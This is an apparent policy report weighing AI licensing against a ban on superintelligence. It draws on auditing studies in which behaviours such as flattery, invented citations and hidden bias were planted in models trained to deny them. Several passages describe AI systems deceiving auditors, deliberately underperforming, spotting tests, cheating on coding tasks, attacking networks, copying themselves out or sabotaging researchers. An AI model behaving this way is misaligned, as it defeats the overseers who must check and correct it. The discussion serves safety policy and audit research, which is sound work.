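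Human teams are scarce, and they can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator on 56 models in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave four models per behaviour. The investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each examination and succeeded if any was right.

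| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus reports from an automated auditing program called Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that wrote many opening words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a second AI that got the model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
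| Chat, plus a second AI that gave the model plain text to continue | 58.0% |

The three best methods didn't look inside the model. Tools that did look inside raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on models with the stronger training against confession.

This counts against the assumption that deeper access always improves an audit. Ordinary customer access still isn't enough, because the best methods required control over how the model's answer began or the ability to use the model outside the normal chat format. A licence should guarantee auditors that access. No set of tools included the training data that the successful human teams had, and a better investigator might also have made better use of the internal tools. For example, one tool found signs of competitive programming inside a model that cheated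 on coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Success depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The best method found the planted behaviour 86.6% of the time in the easiest group, whose models had learned it from documents describing it. Models in the hardest group had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. In that group, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Even in the easiest group, the best method fell just short of the catch rate that licensing needed in the earlier example with 2,000 systems. An authority also wouldn't know whether a new frontier model was more like the easiest group or the hardest.

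Repeating the audit would probably find more, because the investigator sometimes succeeded in one run and failed in the next. But each run can add as many as ten new suspicions that someone has to check. The success rates also don't show how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model, since all 56 models had something to find. False accusations could be a serious problem with some tools, because the changes meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they didn't have. In a real audit, this could cause a model to be wrongly rejected.

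Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of a model, whereas a behaviour that develops without being planted might be more spread out. A planted behaviour can also be described in one sentence, and the researchers know when an auditor has found it. A real model might have a mixture of habits that vary with the situation, and an auditor who found nothing couldn't tell whether there was nothing to find. But a fault that nobody trained the model to hide could be easier to find. The benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but it can't provide the catch rate that a licensing authority needs.

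In an experiment closer to natural conditions, Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then developed other misbehaviour that nobody had directly trained. When it received ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in the lens, and later safety training only partly removed them. But the model's developers had first trained it on documents about cheating, and the words were already present at that stage. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the lens would detect a motive that arose without such training.

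### Should opaque systems make important decisions?

Since auditors can't yet reliably establish a powerful model's reasons, an authority has to decide whether to license opaque systems for important decisions at all. *AI and the expert* (Ross 2022) discusses the philosopher Scott Robbins, who would keep them out of areas such as criminal sentencing and lending. Robbins argues that decisions there must not rest on inappropriate grounds, and that nobody can ensure this if the grounds are hidden. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin adds that a transparent model may be able to find the same patterns as an opaque one. In 2019 she wrote that she had not yet come across an important decision that needed an opaque model.

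Rudin's argument is strong for tasks like predicting deaths from pneumonia, where a model uses a limited set of facts about each patient. Caruana and colleagues built a readable model for that task that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones. Rudin's argument is much weaker for general-purpose language models, because nobody has built a transparent one with similar abilities. Refusing every opaque system would ban language models from these decisions.

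People are opaque too. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but she can't observe the workings of her own brain and may not know that she is biased. Ross reports that Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that many proposed rules would hold AI to a standard of transparency higher than people normally meet and higher than necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) accept that there may be a double standard but think it is appropriate.

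Scale is one good argument for the stricter standard. A biased judge affects the cases in one courtroom, while a biased model could affect every court that uses it. But the same fact makes the model easier to test. An auditor can run one case through it 1,000 times and change only the defendant's race, which nobody can do with a judge. A fair rule might therefore require less explanation from a system that auditors can test this thoroughly, and more from one they can't.

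Ross thinks opaque AI is better compared to experts than to ordinary people. Patients can't follow all of a doctor's reasoning, but they can reasonably trust it because institutions train doctors, license them and remove bad ones. Opaque AI might earn trust in a similar way. Before using it, Ross would ask whether the decision has ethically significant consequences and whether a transparent process could do the job equally well. If the consequences are significant and no transparent process would do as well, the benefits of success must outweigh both the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task. The opaque pneumonia model would fail this test because a readable one could do the same job.

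The comparison with doctors has a weakness, because other doctors can question a doctor's reasoning, but a model may be too complex for anyone to fully understand. Ross acknowledges this, and also that AI lacks the long record that makes medical institutions trustworthy. The suggestion to replace that record by counting a model's passes through its training data instead of years is unconvincing, because repeating the same data provides no new evidence about how the model performs in the world. Another suggestion, checking whether several independently built models agree, would provide better evidence, but only if their mistakes were unrelated, unlike those of the nine AI judges described earlier.

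The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that reliability can be enough to justify using a system, even if no one can explain how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If an opaque system makes more accurate diagnoses than a transparent one, insisting on transparency could lead to avoidable deaths.

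The pneumonia model looks like a counterexample to London's view, because it was accurate on the records but would have been deadly in use. A defender can reply that the records were the wrong test, and that a trial in which hospitals used the model to decide whom to admit would have exposed the danger. That is true, but the trial would have risked patients' lives to discover what the researchers learned by reading one rule. Reliability alone is a reasonable standard for a narrow tool whose mistakes are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to survive, but a poor one for preventing rare catastrophes or for an agent that will act in situations unlike its tests.

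Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that no system is wholly inscrutable. Somebody chose each system's purpose, data and tests, and decided that it was good enough to use. An auditor can examine those decisions and measure the results, even if nobody can explain each output. On this view, a company that uses a system without adequate grounds for trusting it commits malpractice and can't blame the technology.

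Kroll also doesn't want a law requiring an explanation for every decision. Wrong answers can come with plausible explanations, and people tend to trust what a machine tells them. Careful validation does more good. Suppose a credit model learns that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and gives them higher scores. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could dress better to get a loan, so reviewers should reject the model even if the correlation is strong.

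But reviewers can reject the model for relying on clothing only if they know that it does, so validation sometimes depends on finding a cause. Finding this one is easy when clothing is an item on a form, but much harder when the model has learned from photographs. A critic could also object that Kroll has in mind software built for a specific purpose, while frontier models acquire abilities that their developers didn't plan. A defender can answer that releasing such a model is still a choice, and that a developer who can't show what it is fit for should offer it for fewer uses. This answer suits a licensing system, because the developer has to prove that its model is safe enough, and the application is weaker if nobody can understand the model.

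## Would licensing restrict too much?

An authority that can't establish why a model behaves as it does may refuse many safe models. Some critics think these refusals, together with the cost and delay of applying, would do more damage than licensing is meant to prevent. They would rather punish harmful uses, make developers disclose what they know, or let injured people sue.

In public, the Trump administration agrees with critics who say licensing would restrict too much. In July 2026 its departing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won’t Create ‘FDA for AI’* (2026). He objected to a central agency that would require "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out". Only weeks earlier, officials had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

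Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes FDA-style approval, but he thinks the administration's informal version may be worse. He points out in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse* (2026) that an agency created by Congress would have to decide on technical grounds, publish its reasons and hear appeals. He wants a law with clear criteria that applies only to significant risks. If that law also required developers to prove their models safe, it would create a narrow form of licensing.

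### Would a licence protect the largest companies?

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, when it oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he writes that these licences kept out competitors and enriched the companies that held them. Broadcasters were supposed to promote diverse voices and fairness in return, but used their political power to weaken those duties. Wheeler expects AI licences to work out the same way.

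The comparison is flawed because a spectrum licence has to exclude someone, since two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, whereas any number of developers could pass the same safety audit. Wheeler himself prefers the FCC's standards for devices that emit radio signals. The talking toy Tickle Me Elmo had to meet them, however its maker chose to design it. Requiring products to meet a public standard before sale is close to requiring a safety licence, and it hasn't given any company a monopoly on toys.

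The cost of an audit can still keep out companies that the law would allow. The $1 million audit described earlier would take 20% of the revenue of a company that earned $5 million a year. The usual reply is to exempt companies below a high spending or revenue threshold, which spares start-ups. This does less for a mid-sized company just above the threshold, which would have the same duties as a rival many times its size.

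Wheeler's other objection is that he expects people to build "pirate AI" from free, downloadable models. He compares this to an unlicensed radio station he once helped to shut down, which consisted of a laptop and a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The threshold strengthens his objection, because a licence limited to the largest developers wouldn't cover these systems. Lowering the threshold would cover more of them but protect fewer small firms.

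Some opponents doubt the motives of companies that ask for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) reports. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has since warned companies against using safety fears to obtain an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). One test of a company's proposal for regulation is whether it would cost competitors more than the company itself. Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of its smaller competitors.

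### Is a licence a restraint on speech?

American courts usually strike down rules that require official permission before publication, which they call "prior restraints". Chatbots write essays, jokes and political arguments, so critics fear that an official who could refuse to license a model could also control what it writes. Londoño thinks the risk of retaliation is particularly high for a product people use to express themselves. An administration might, for example, delay licensing a chatbot that criticised the president and call the delay a safety review.

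In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but US export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling doesn't bind other courts. The panel also based its decision on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. Nobody reads a model's weights that way, so a court might treat them differently.

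The objection is most serious for a full licence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that the censor must carry the burden of proof, decide quickly and go promptly to a judge. *Certified Safe* would put that burden on the developer. The FRONTIER Act would probably do better in court, because the government has to justify a suspension and act within fixed time limits.

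A licence could also avoid judging ideas. In 2002 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to require permits for large gatherings in its parks, without the safeguards the Court had demanded of film censors, because the city's rules did not depend on what people planned to say and limited officials' discretion. A test of whether a model can break into a hospital network has little to do with the opinions in its output, but a test for "harmful misinformation" would be much harder to defend. The speech objection is therefore a good reason to confine licensing to specific physical and cyber dangers, and to publish the criteria.

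### Should the law regulate uses instead?

The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues that the law should punish people who misuse AI and leave developers free to build it. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't regulate how companies make hammers. Willison (2024) quotes a similar argument from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who says a model's creator can't prevent every harmful use, just as the creator of a web browser or a calculator can't. Howard would regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

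The argument works well when a person decides to do harm and the police can find that person. It works badly for the break-in at Hugging Face, where the agents picked the target themselves during testing, without a customer or criminal telling them to attack. The argument also assumes that punishment comes soon enough to matter, which is doubtful if the attacker is a foreign gang or the weapon is a new disease.

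Regulating uses of AI might not be less burdensome than licensing. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* warns that this approach sounds market-friendly but often covers far more activity. If ten frontier developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, the total would be $50 million. If 100,000 employers, banks and clinics each had to spend $2,000 to show that their use of AI was lawful, the total would be $200 million, and many of those paying would be small organizations. This is a problem for Howard's proposal, but not for a16z's if that proposal means only enforcing existing laws.

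Another criticism is that one approval can't cover everything a system will later do. A commentary in Fortune (2026) asks how a regulator could certify what a model will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use, and compares this to how governments regulate driving and medicine. But drivers and doctors need licences before they start, so the comparison supports adding supervision to a licence more than dropping the licence.

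The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating models or uses, as governments do with banks and insurers. Inspectors could then examine internal systems that customers never see, and a company could update its models without asking permission each time. But a well-run company could still release a dangerous model unless inspectors had the power to stop it.

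### Can disclosure and liability do the job?

In *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, Mangu-Ward (2024) doubts that politicians will see the way forward for AI before the best technologists, who are struggling to see it themselves. Disclosure and liability need less foresight than licensing because they don't require an official to write the right test in advance. A company can disclose a danger as soon as it finds one, and a court can apply the ordinary duty of reasonable care to a technology that no lawmaker anticipated.

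In *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, Zhang (2024) argues that regulators have tended to overreact to new communications technologies. He considers licensing chatbots unnecessary and harmful to competition, and prefers transparency, audits and lawsuits. He would have courts decide those lawsuits using the Hand formula, under which a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. But Zhang is writing about risks from what chatbots say, such as bias and misinformation. Rival sources can't undo a cyberattack the way they can correct a false statement.

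Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society an expected $500 million, so a careful company should take it. But a company worth $2 billion can lose no more than $2 billion, so the precaution saves it an expected $10 million, far less than the cost. The precaution would make financial sense only for a company worth more than $20 billion.

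Liability is therefore weakest for the small companies that a high threshold would exempt from licensing. Compulsory insurance could help, since insurers would charge careless companies more, but few would cover a $100 billion loss. Howard adds that liability for the creators of general-purpose tools would favour big businesses with large legal teams. Anyone who opposes licensing because it protects incumbents should worry about strict liability for the same reason.

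Disclosure helps customers avoid a dangerous product, but it does not protect people who never chose that product, such as patients in a hospital that someone uses an AI model to attack. Disclosure and liability may well be enough for harms that fall mostly on a system's own users and that its maker can afford to compensate, but they are a poor substitute for a licence when the harm falls on strangers and could exceed what the company is worth.

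### What drug approval has cost and saved

Medicine offers evidence about both clearing unsafe products and rejecting safe ones. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which kept the 60-day review deadline from running out. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide but very few in the United States, where the exposure came mostly from samples the company had given to doctors.

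Kelsey's caution succeeded partly because other countries used the drug first and discovered the danger. Companies often release an AI model in many countries at once, so a regulator learns little from a delay unless someone tests the model in the meantime.

Delay can also lead to deaths. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency had to review their applications faster. Until then, according to Marginal Revolution (2006), an economics blog, millions of dollars of investment were regularly held up for lack of a reviewer who would have cost far less.

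Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, used sales figures and the dates of approvals and withdrawals to estimate that getting drugs sooner was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 extra years of life. To estimate the harm, they counted drugs submitted under the faster review system that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons. Even blaming every withdrawal on the faster reviews and assuming that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody, they put the loss at no more than about 56,000 years of life.

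The result is closer in monetary terms. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, give a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a maximum safety cost of $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. With the lowest gain and the highest safety cost, the net gain is only $1.4 billion.

The result also depends heavily on one drug, the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. It raised the risk of heart attacks, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008), the journal version of the research, relied on deaths reported to the FDA, and such reports miss many cases. Replacing them with a separate 2005 estimate of deaths from Vioxx turns the gain into a loss of between $1 billion and $201 billion. Faster reviews may still have been worthwhile, since Vioxx might have passed a slower review too.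 But wrongly approving one drug can outweigh the benefits of approving many others quickly, and the same would be true of AI models if a few of them could cause very large losses.

Regulators can at least see their false clearances. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that of the 528 new drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009, 22 (4.2%) later left the market. There is no matching figure for false rejections, because patients never take a refused drug, so nobody learns how many it would have helped. An AI authority would have the same gap in its records, but it could narrow it by allowing closely supervised use of a random sample of borderline models, provided that none of them could cause a catastrophe.

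### Which mistake would a regulator fear more?

An official who wants to avoid blame will refuse too much, because journalists can find the victims of a wrong approval, while the victims of a wrong refusal usually never learn that the drug would have saved them. President Kennedy gave the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide, but officials seldom get medals for approving a useful drug six months early.

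In the earlier example, a safe system was worth 10 units and an unsafe one did 1,000 units of harm, so society gains from a release if the chance that the system is unsafe is below about 1%. An official who feels the full blame for harm but only a tenth of the blame for a lost benefit would refuse any system with more than about a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, including those between 0.1% and 1% that society would gain from releasing.

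This bias might be weaker for AI, or even reversed. Investigators may never learn which model a criminal gang used, so a false clearance could go unnoticed. A refusal would draw attention, because the developer would complain loudly and millions of customers might be waiting for the model. An administration that wants the country to lead in AI may also pressure its officials to approve models.

Either bias would be easier to see if the authority published how serious it considers each mistake. In clinical trials, researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of declaring that an ineffective drug works and a 10% or 20% chance of missing one that does, regardless of how serious each mistake would be. Grieve (2024), in *Optimising the Trade-Off Between Type I and Type II Errors*, calls these error rates arbitrary. An AI authority that copied the 5% limit would be strict enough for some systems and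 far too lenient for others.

### Deadlines, fast tracks and competing auditors

Delay would probably matter more for AI than for most medicines, because models go out of date quickly. In the earlier example, licensing was worth 4.1 units per system. If the audit used up a quarter of each model's useful life, and the harm from unsafe models it missed stayed the same, that would fall to 2.2. Licensing would be worse than a ban if the audit used up more than about 54% of a model's useful life, which is roughly six and a half months for a model that stays useful for a year.

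A deadline can prevent such a delay if the authority has enough staff to meet it. The drug fees are encouraging because they paid for reviewers and came with a requirement for quick reviews.

Regulators can also create faster routes for some applications. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* examines the years 1980 to 2022, and over half of the drugs it covers had a special designation or an expedited route. An AI authority could likewise give a small update a short review and save the full audit for a model with new dangerous abilities. But faster approval often means accepting weaker evidence. Since 1992, more than one in ten new drugs have been approved on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that stands in for whether patients live longer. Most AI safety tests are already surrogates, so regulators have less room to relax them.

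Competing auditors could shorten the wait for audits and keep one slow office from holding up the whole industry, but developers could then look for a lenient auditor.

None of these measures would stop a government from refusing to license a model for political reasons. An official can meet every deadline and still punish a company that the president dislikes. Published criteria and independent auditors would make this harder to hide, and a court could reverse the decision, but perhaps only after a competitor had taken the company's customers. This is a strong objection to licensing. But rejecting licensing wouldn't remove the danger, since the export order against Fable 5 showed that a government can do similar damage without a licensing law.

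## What is the case for a ban instead?

People who want a ban also expect regulators to make mistakes, but they worry mostly about wrong approvals. They think a sufficiently powerful AI system could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. A regulator that approved such a system by mistake could not correct the error, so they don't want any regulator to have the power to approve one.

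### What advocates want to ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI. They want the prohibition to last until scientists broadly agree that the work can go ahead "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in", as quoted in a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026). This is technically a pause, because meeting those two conditions could end it, but no company could end it by proving that its own system was safe. The institute's 2023 open letter asked for only a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

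The statement leaves open how governments would enforce the prohibition. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be catastrophic, proposed a treaty to enforce one. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. It would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes compliance with the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using safe existing AI applications. The limits would last until AI development could continue without the risk of catastrophe, which might take decades.

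*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building agents that can write and run new code without limits set in advance by people. The paper, by four researchers then at Hugging Face, ranks systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and whether to continue, and fully autonomous agents are at the top. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk grows with each level because people give up more control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people recognised the error by checking other sources of information.

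A fully autonomous agent doesn't have to be very intelligent. A mediocre one with access to a company's bank account could do a lot of damage, whereas a superintelligent system that could only answer questions wouldn't be fully autonomous. Most harm from a mediocre agent would be recoverable, so the case against it depends on whether people can keep enough control over it, not on the risk of human extinction. A licence could require that control without forbidding the agent altogether, which makes full autonomy easier to reconcile with licensing than superintelligence is.

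### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) on 23 September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the act would permanently forbid anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

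Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill would therefore ban superintelligence but license other advanced AI, much as *Certified Safe* proposes. A developer could not get a superintelligent system approved even with strong evidence that it was safe.

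| Proposal | What it forbids | What would end the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and some research | A way to continue without the risk of catastrophe |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Developing fully autonomous agents | No stated condition |
| Sanders–Casar bill, permanent ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Only a new law |
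| Sanders–Casar bill, pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | A fully staffed department with clear rules |

The pause could end before anyone had learned how to make advanced AI safe, because the condition for ending it concerns the government's readiness. A president could end it quickly by filling the department with sympathetic officials and approving weak rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. The 2025 statement has a more relevant condition, scientific consensus, but doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed.

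The sponsors' press release, reprinted as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors compare these penalties to the existing punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone had built.

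Accounts differ on how the bill treats systems that fall short of superintelligence but have some worrying abilities. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters because current models can already deceive people, and a strict ban on that ability could outlaw nearly all of them. The press release says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a developer could sometimes repair a system instead of losing it.

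Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the current path, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but said it preferred "a more measured approach". The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January, although its sponsors want Democrats to prioritize it in the next one. President Trump would almost certainly veto it.

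### Can anyone recognise superintelligence before building it?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. The bill's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered a system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. By 23 September, the press release required a system to exceed human performance across "most domains". A model that beats skilled people at 45 of 100 tasks and equals them at another 20 would probably have been superintelligence under the early wording, since it matches or exceeds them at 65, but it isn't under the later one.

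Neither version specifies which tasks count, or whether "human performance" means the performance of an average adult, a professional or the best person. A model could exceed the average adult in most subjects long before it exceeded the best specialists. Someone would have to write an official list of tasks and human scores, and test the model against it. Testing is possible only after the developer has built at least part of the model, and by then the developer may already have broken the law.

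The bill also counts a system as superintelligent if it can destroy or disempower humanity. This criterion is closer to what the sponsors fear, but no auditor could safely test for it directly. An auditor would have to infer that ability from lesser ones, such as designing a virus or taking over a computer network, and two competent auditors could disagree about how many of these a system needs to qualify.

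Hawley's 2025 bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, uses a narrower definition than the Sanders–Casar bill. Under Hawley's bill, a system counts as superintelligent only if it has all of several listed characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them. The Sanders–Casar bill covers any system that meets either of its two tests, so it should catch more dangerous systems, but also more that aren't dangerous.

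A developer can't run either test on a model that doesn't exist yet, and can only forecast its abilities. In practice, officials would have to enforce the permanent ban through the licensing part of the bill, by reading the developer's plan and refusing permission if the model might become superintelligent. They could also order tests during training and stop the training if the model's abilities grew faster than expected.

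Vagueness is a particular problem when the penalty is 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Advocates can reply that a careful company doesn't need to know exactly where the line is to stay well away from it. The law would then deter companies, but a jury still couldn't tell whether a company had crossed the line. MIRI's treaty avoids this problem for training runs by counting operations, but it also forbids many models that no one thinks are superintelligent.

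President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" less clear. On 29 September, he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He did so because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes from his remarks that he didn't know the word already had a specific meaning. A statute can define its own terms, but a voter who hears about a ban on "superintelligence" might now think it covers every chatbot.

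### Argument 1: nobody could undo the loss

Investigators can learn from a plane crash, but nobody could correct a licensing mistake after a catastrophe that killed everyone or put an AI system permanently in control. Auditors would therefore have to identify every dangerous system, including the first.

Even very accurate audits could eventually approve a catastrophic system. Suppose that 10% of the superintelligent systems submitted for approval would cause a permanent catastrophe, and that audits catch 99% of those. Each application would carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. After 100 applications, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. No audit of frontier models has come close to demonstrating 99% accuracy, so the real chance could be far higher.

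The best reply is that a ban can fail too. A secret project that ignored the ban could cause the same permanent catastrophe, and no auditor would have examined its system. The size of the loss is a reason to choose whichever policy makes it less likely, which isn't necessarily a ban. The argument also applies only to systems that could cause such a loss, not to software that screens job applicants or a frontier model whose worst plausible accident is a costly cyberattack.

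Banning AI also does harm that nobody can undo, because people who die waiting for a treatment can't benefit from it later. When the sponsors announced the bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" because better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). But the bill's ban is narrower than the one ITIF objects to. It would let companies build advanced medical AI once the pause ended and the department approved it. The harm would be large only if the pause lasted a long time or if the most valuable discoveries required superintelligence.

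### Argument 2: the danger may come before release

A model could cause serious harm during training or internal use, as in the Hugging Face break-in, so an audit just before release might come too late. A more capable model might copy itself to outside computers or secretly sabotage the research of the people studying it.

Recursive self-improvement, which Casar says the bill targets, would make the problem worse. If each version took days to produce the next, a model could change a lot between audits, and a version might be out of use before auditors finished their report on it.

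Supporters of licensing can answer that a licence can be required before training, not just before release. *Certified Safe* and the licensing part of the Sanders–Casar bill both require this. An authority could also limit how much each new model differs from one that auditors have already examined. For example, it could let developers train with at most three times the computation of an approved model. Going from 10^25 to 10^27 operations would then take five steps, with an audit after each.

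This is a good answer if abilities grow gradually with computation. It fails if a small increase in computation produces a dangerous new ability, or if a model makes itself more capable by improving the software around it, which needs no new training run. An authority that refused permission to train whenever it was unsure what a model would be able to do would end up banning most large training runs near the frontier.

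### Argument 3: audits fail when they matter most

More capable systems need more accurate audits but are harder to audit well. Stronger models recognise more often that they are being tested, and some can deliberately underperform without being caught. Their tasks can last longer than any test auditors have time to run. A system much more intelligent than its auditors might also deceive them in a way they had never thought of. On this view, better audits of today's models shouldn't reassure anyone about superintelligence.

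Supporters of licensing reply that a licence puts the burden of proof on the developer. If auditors know they can't assess a system, the authority should refuse to license it, which would keep the public as safe as a ban would. Auditors' tools are also improving, and weaker AI systems that auditors trust could help them check stronger ones.

The remaining risk is that an audit fails and nobody notices. A model that fooled its auditors would look exactly like a safe one, so the authority would have no reason to refuse a licence. The best protection would be to test the auditors regularly by planting faults in each new generation of models and counting how many they find. If their success rate fell as the models improved, the authority could stop issuing licences before the audits became worthless. Advocates of a ban can fairly object that a superintelligent system might hide a fault in ways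 unlike any planted one.

### Argument 4: competition will wear the standard down

A licensing authority has to make a new decision on every application, and each refusal can cost a company billions of dollars. The company will argue that a rival's model was no safer, or that a foreign competitor is about to overtake it. Each concession may look small, but an authority that accepted a 0.1% chance of disaster per system and raised that limit by a fifth every year would be accepting about 0.6% after ten years.

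The White House treats AI as a race. Roll Call quotes Trump saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Sanders and Casar argue that companies are racing ahead even while they claim to recognise the dangers and to want to slow down. An official under a president who wanted to win that race would find it hard to keep refusing licences to the country's leading developers, whereas a flat ban would leave officials nothing to negotiate.

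But competition can weaken a ban too. Lawmakers can repeal it, grant exceptions for national security or narrow the definition of what it bans. The bill's wording changed from "match or exceed" to "exceed" before Congress had debated it, though the sponsors may have made the change only to spare ordinary AI. Still, changing a ban requires a public change in the law, whereas a licensing authority can lower its standard in technical guidance that few people read. A licensing law could gain some of the same protection by setting the maximum acceptable risk in the statute.

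Some bans on new technologies have lasted. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. But blinding lasers offered little military advantage over other weapons. Many companies and governments expect superintelligence to bring enormous wealth and power, so a ban on it would face much more pressure.

### Argument 5: a prohibition is easier to check

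An inspector who enforces a limit on computation can count chips, examine records and measure electricity use. The inspector doesn't have to decide whether a model is honest, or whether its safeguards would stop a criminal. Two inspectors are therefore much more likely to agree, and a company has less room to argue. Buildings are even easier to check, because a satellite can photograph them. The draft bill that Sanders's office wrote in March 2026 would have stopped the construction of new AI data centres, including those intended for harmless uses.

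The reply is that a count of operations is easy to check under either a ban or a licence. But a ban on superintelligence as the Sanders–Casar bill defines it would be hard to check, because an inspector would have to compare a system with people across most domains.

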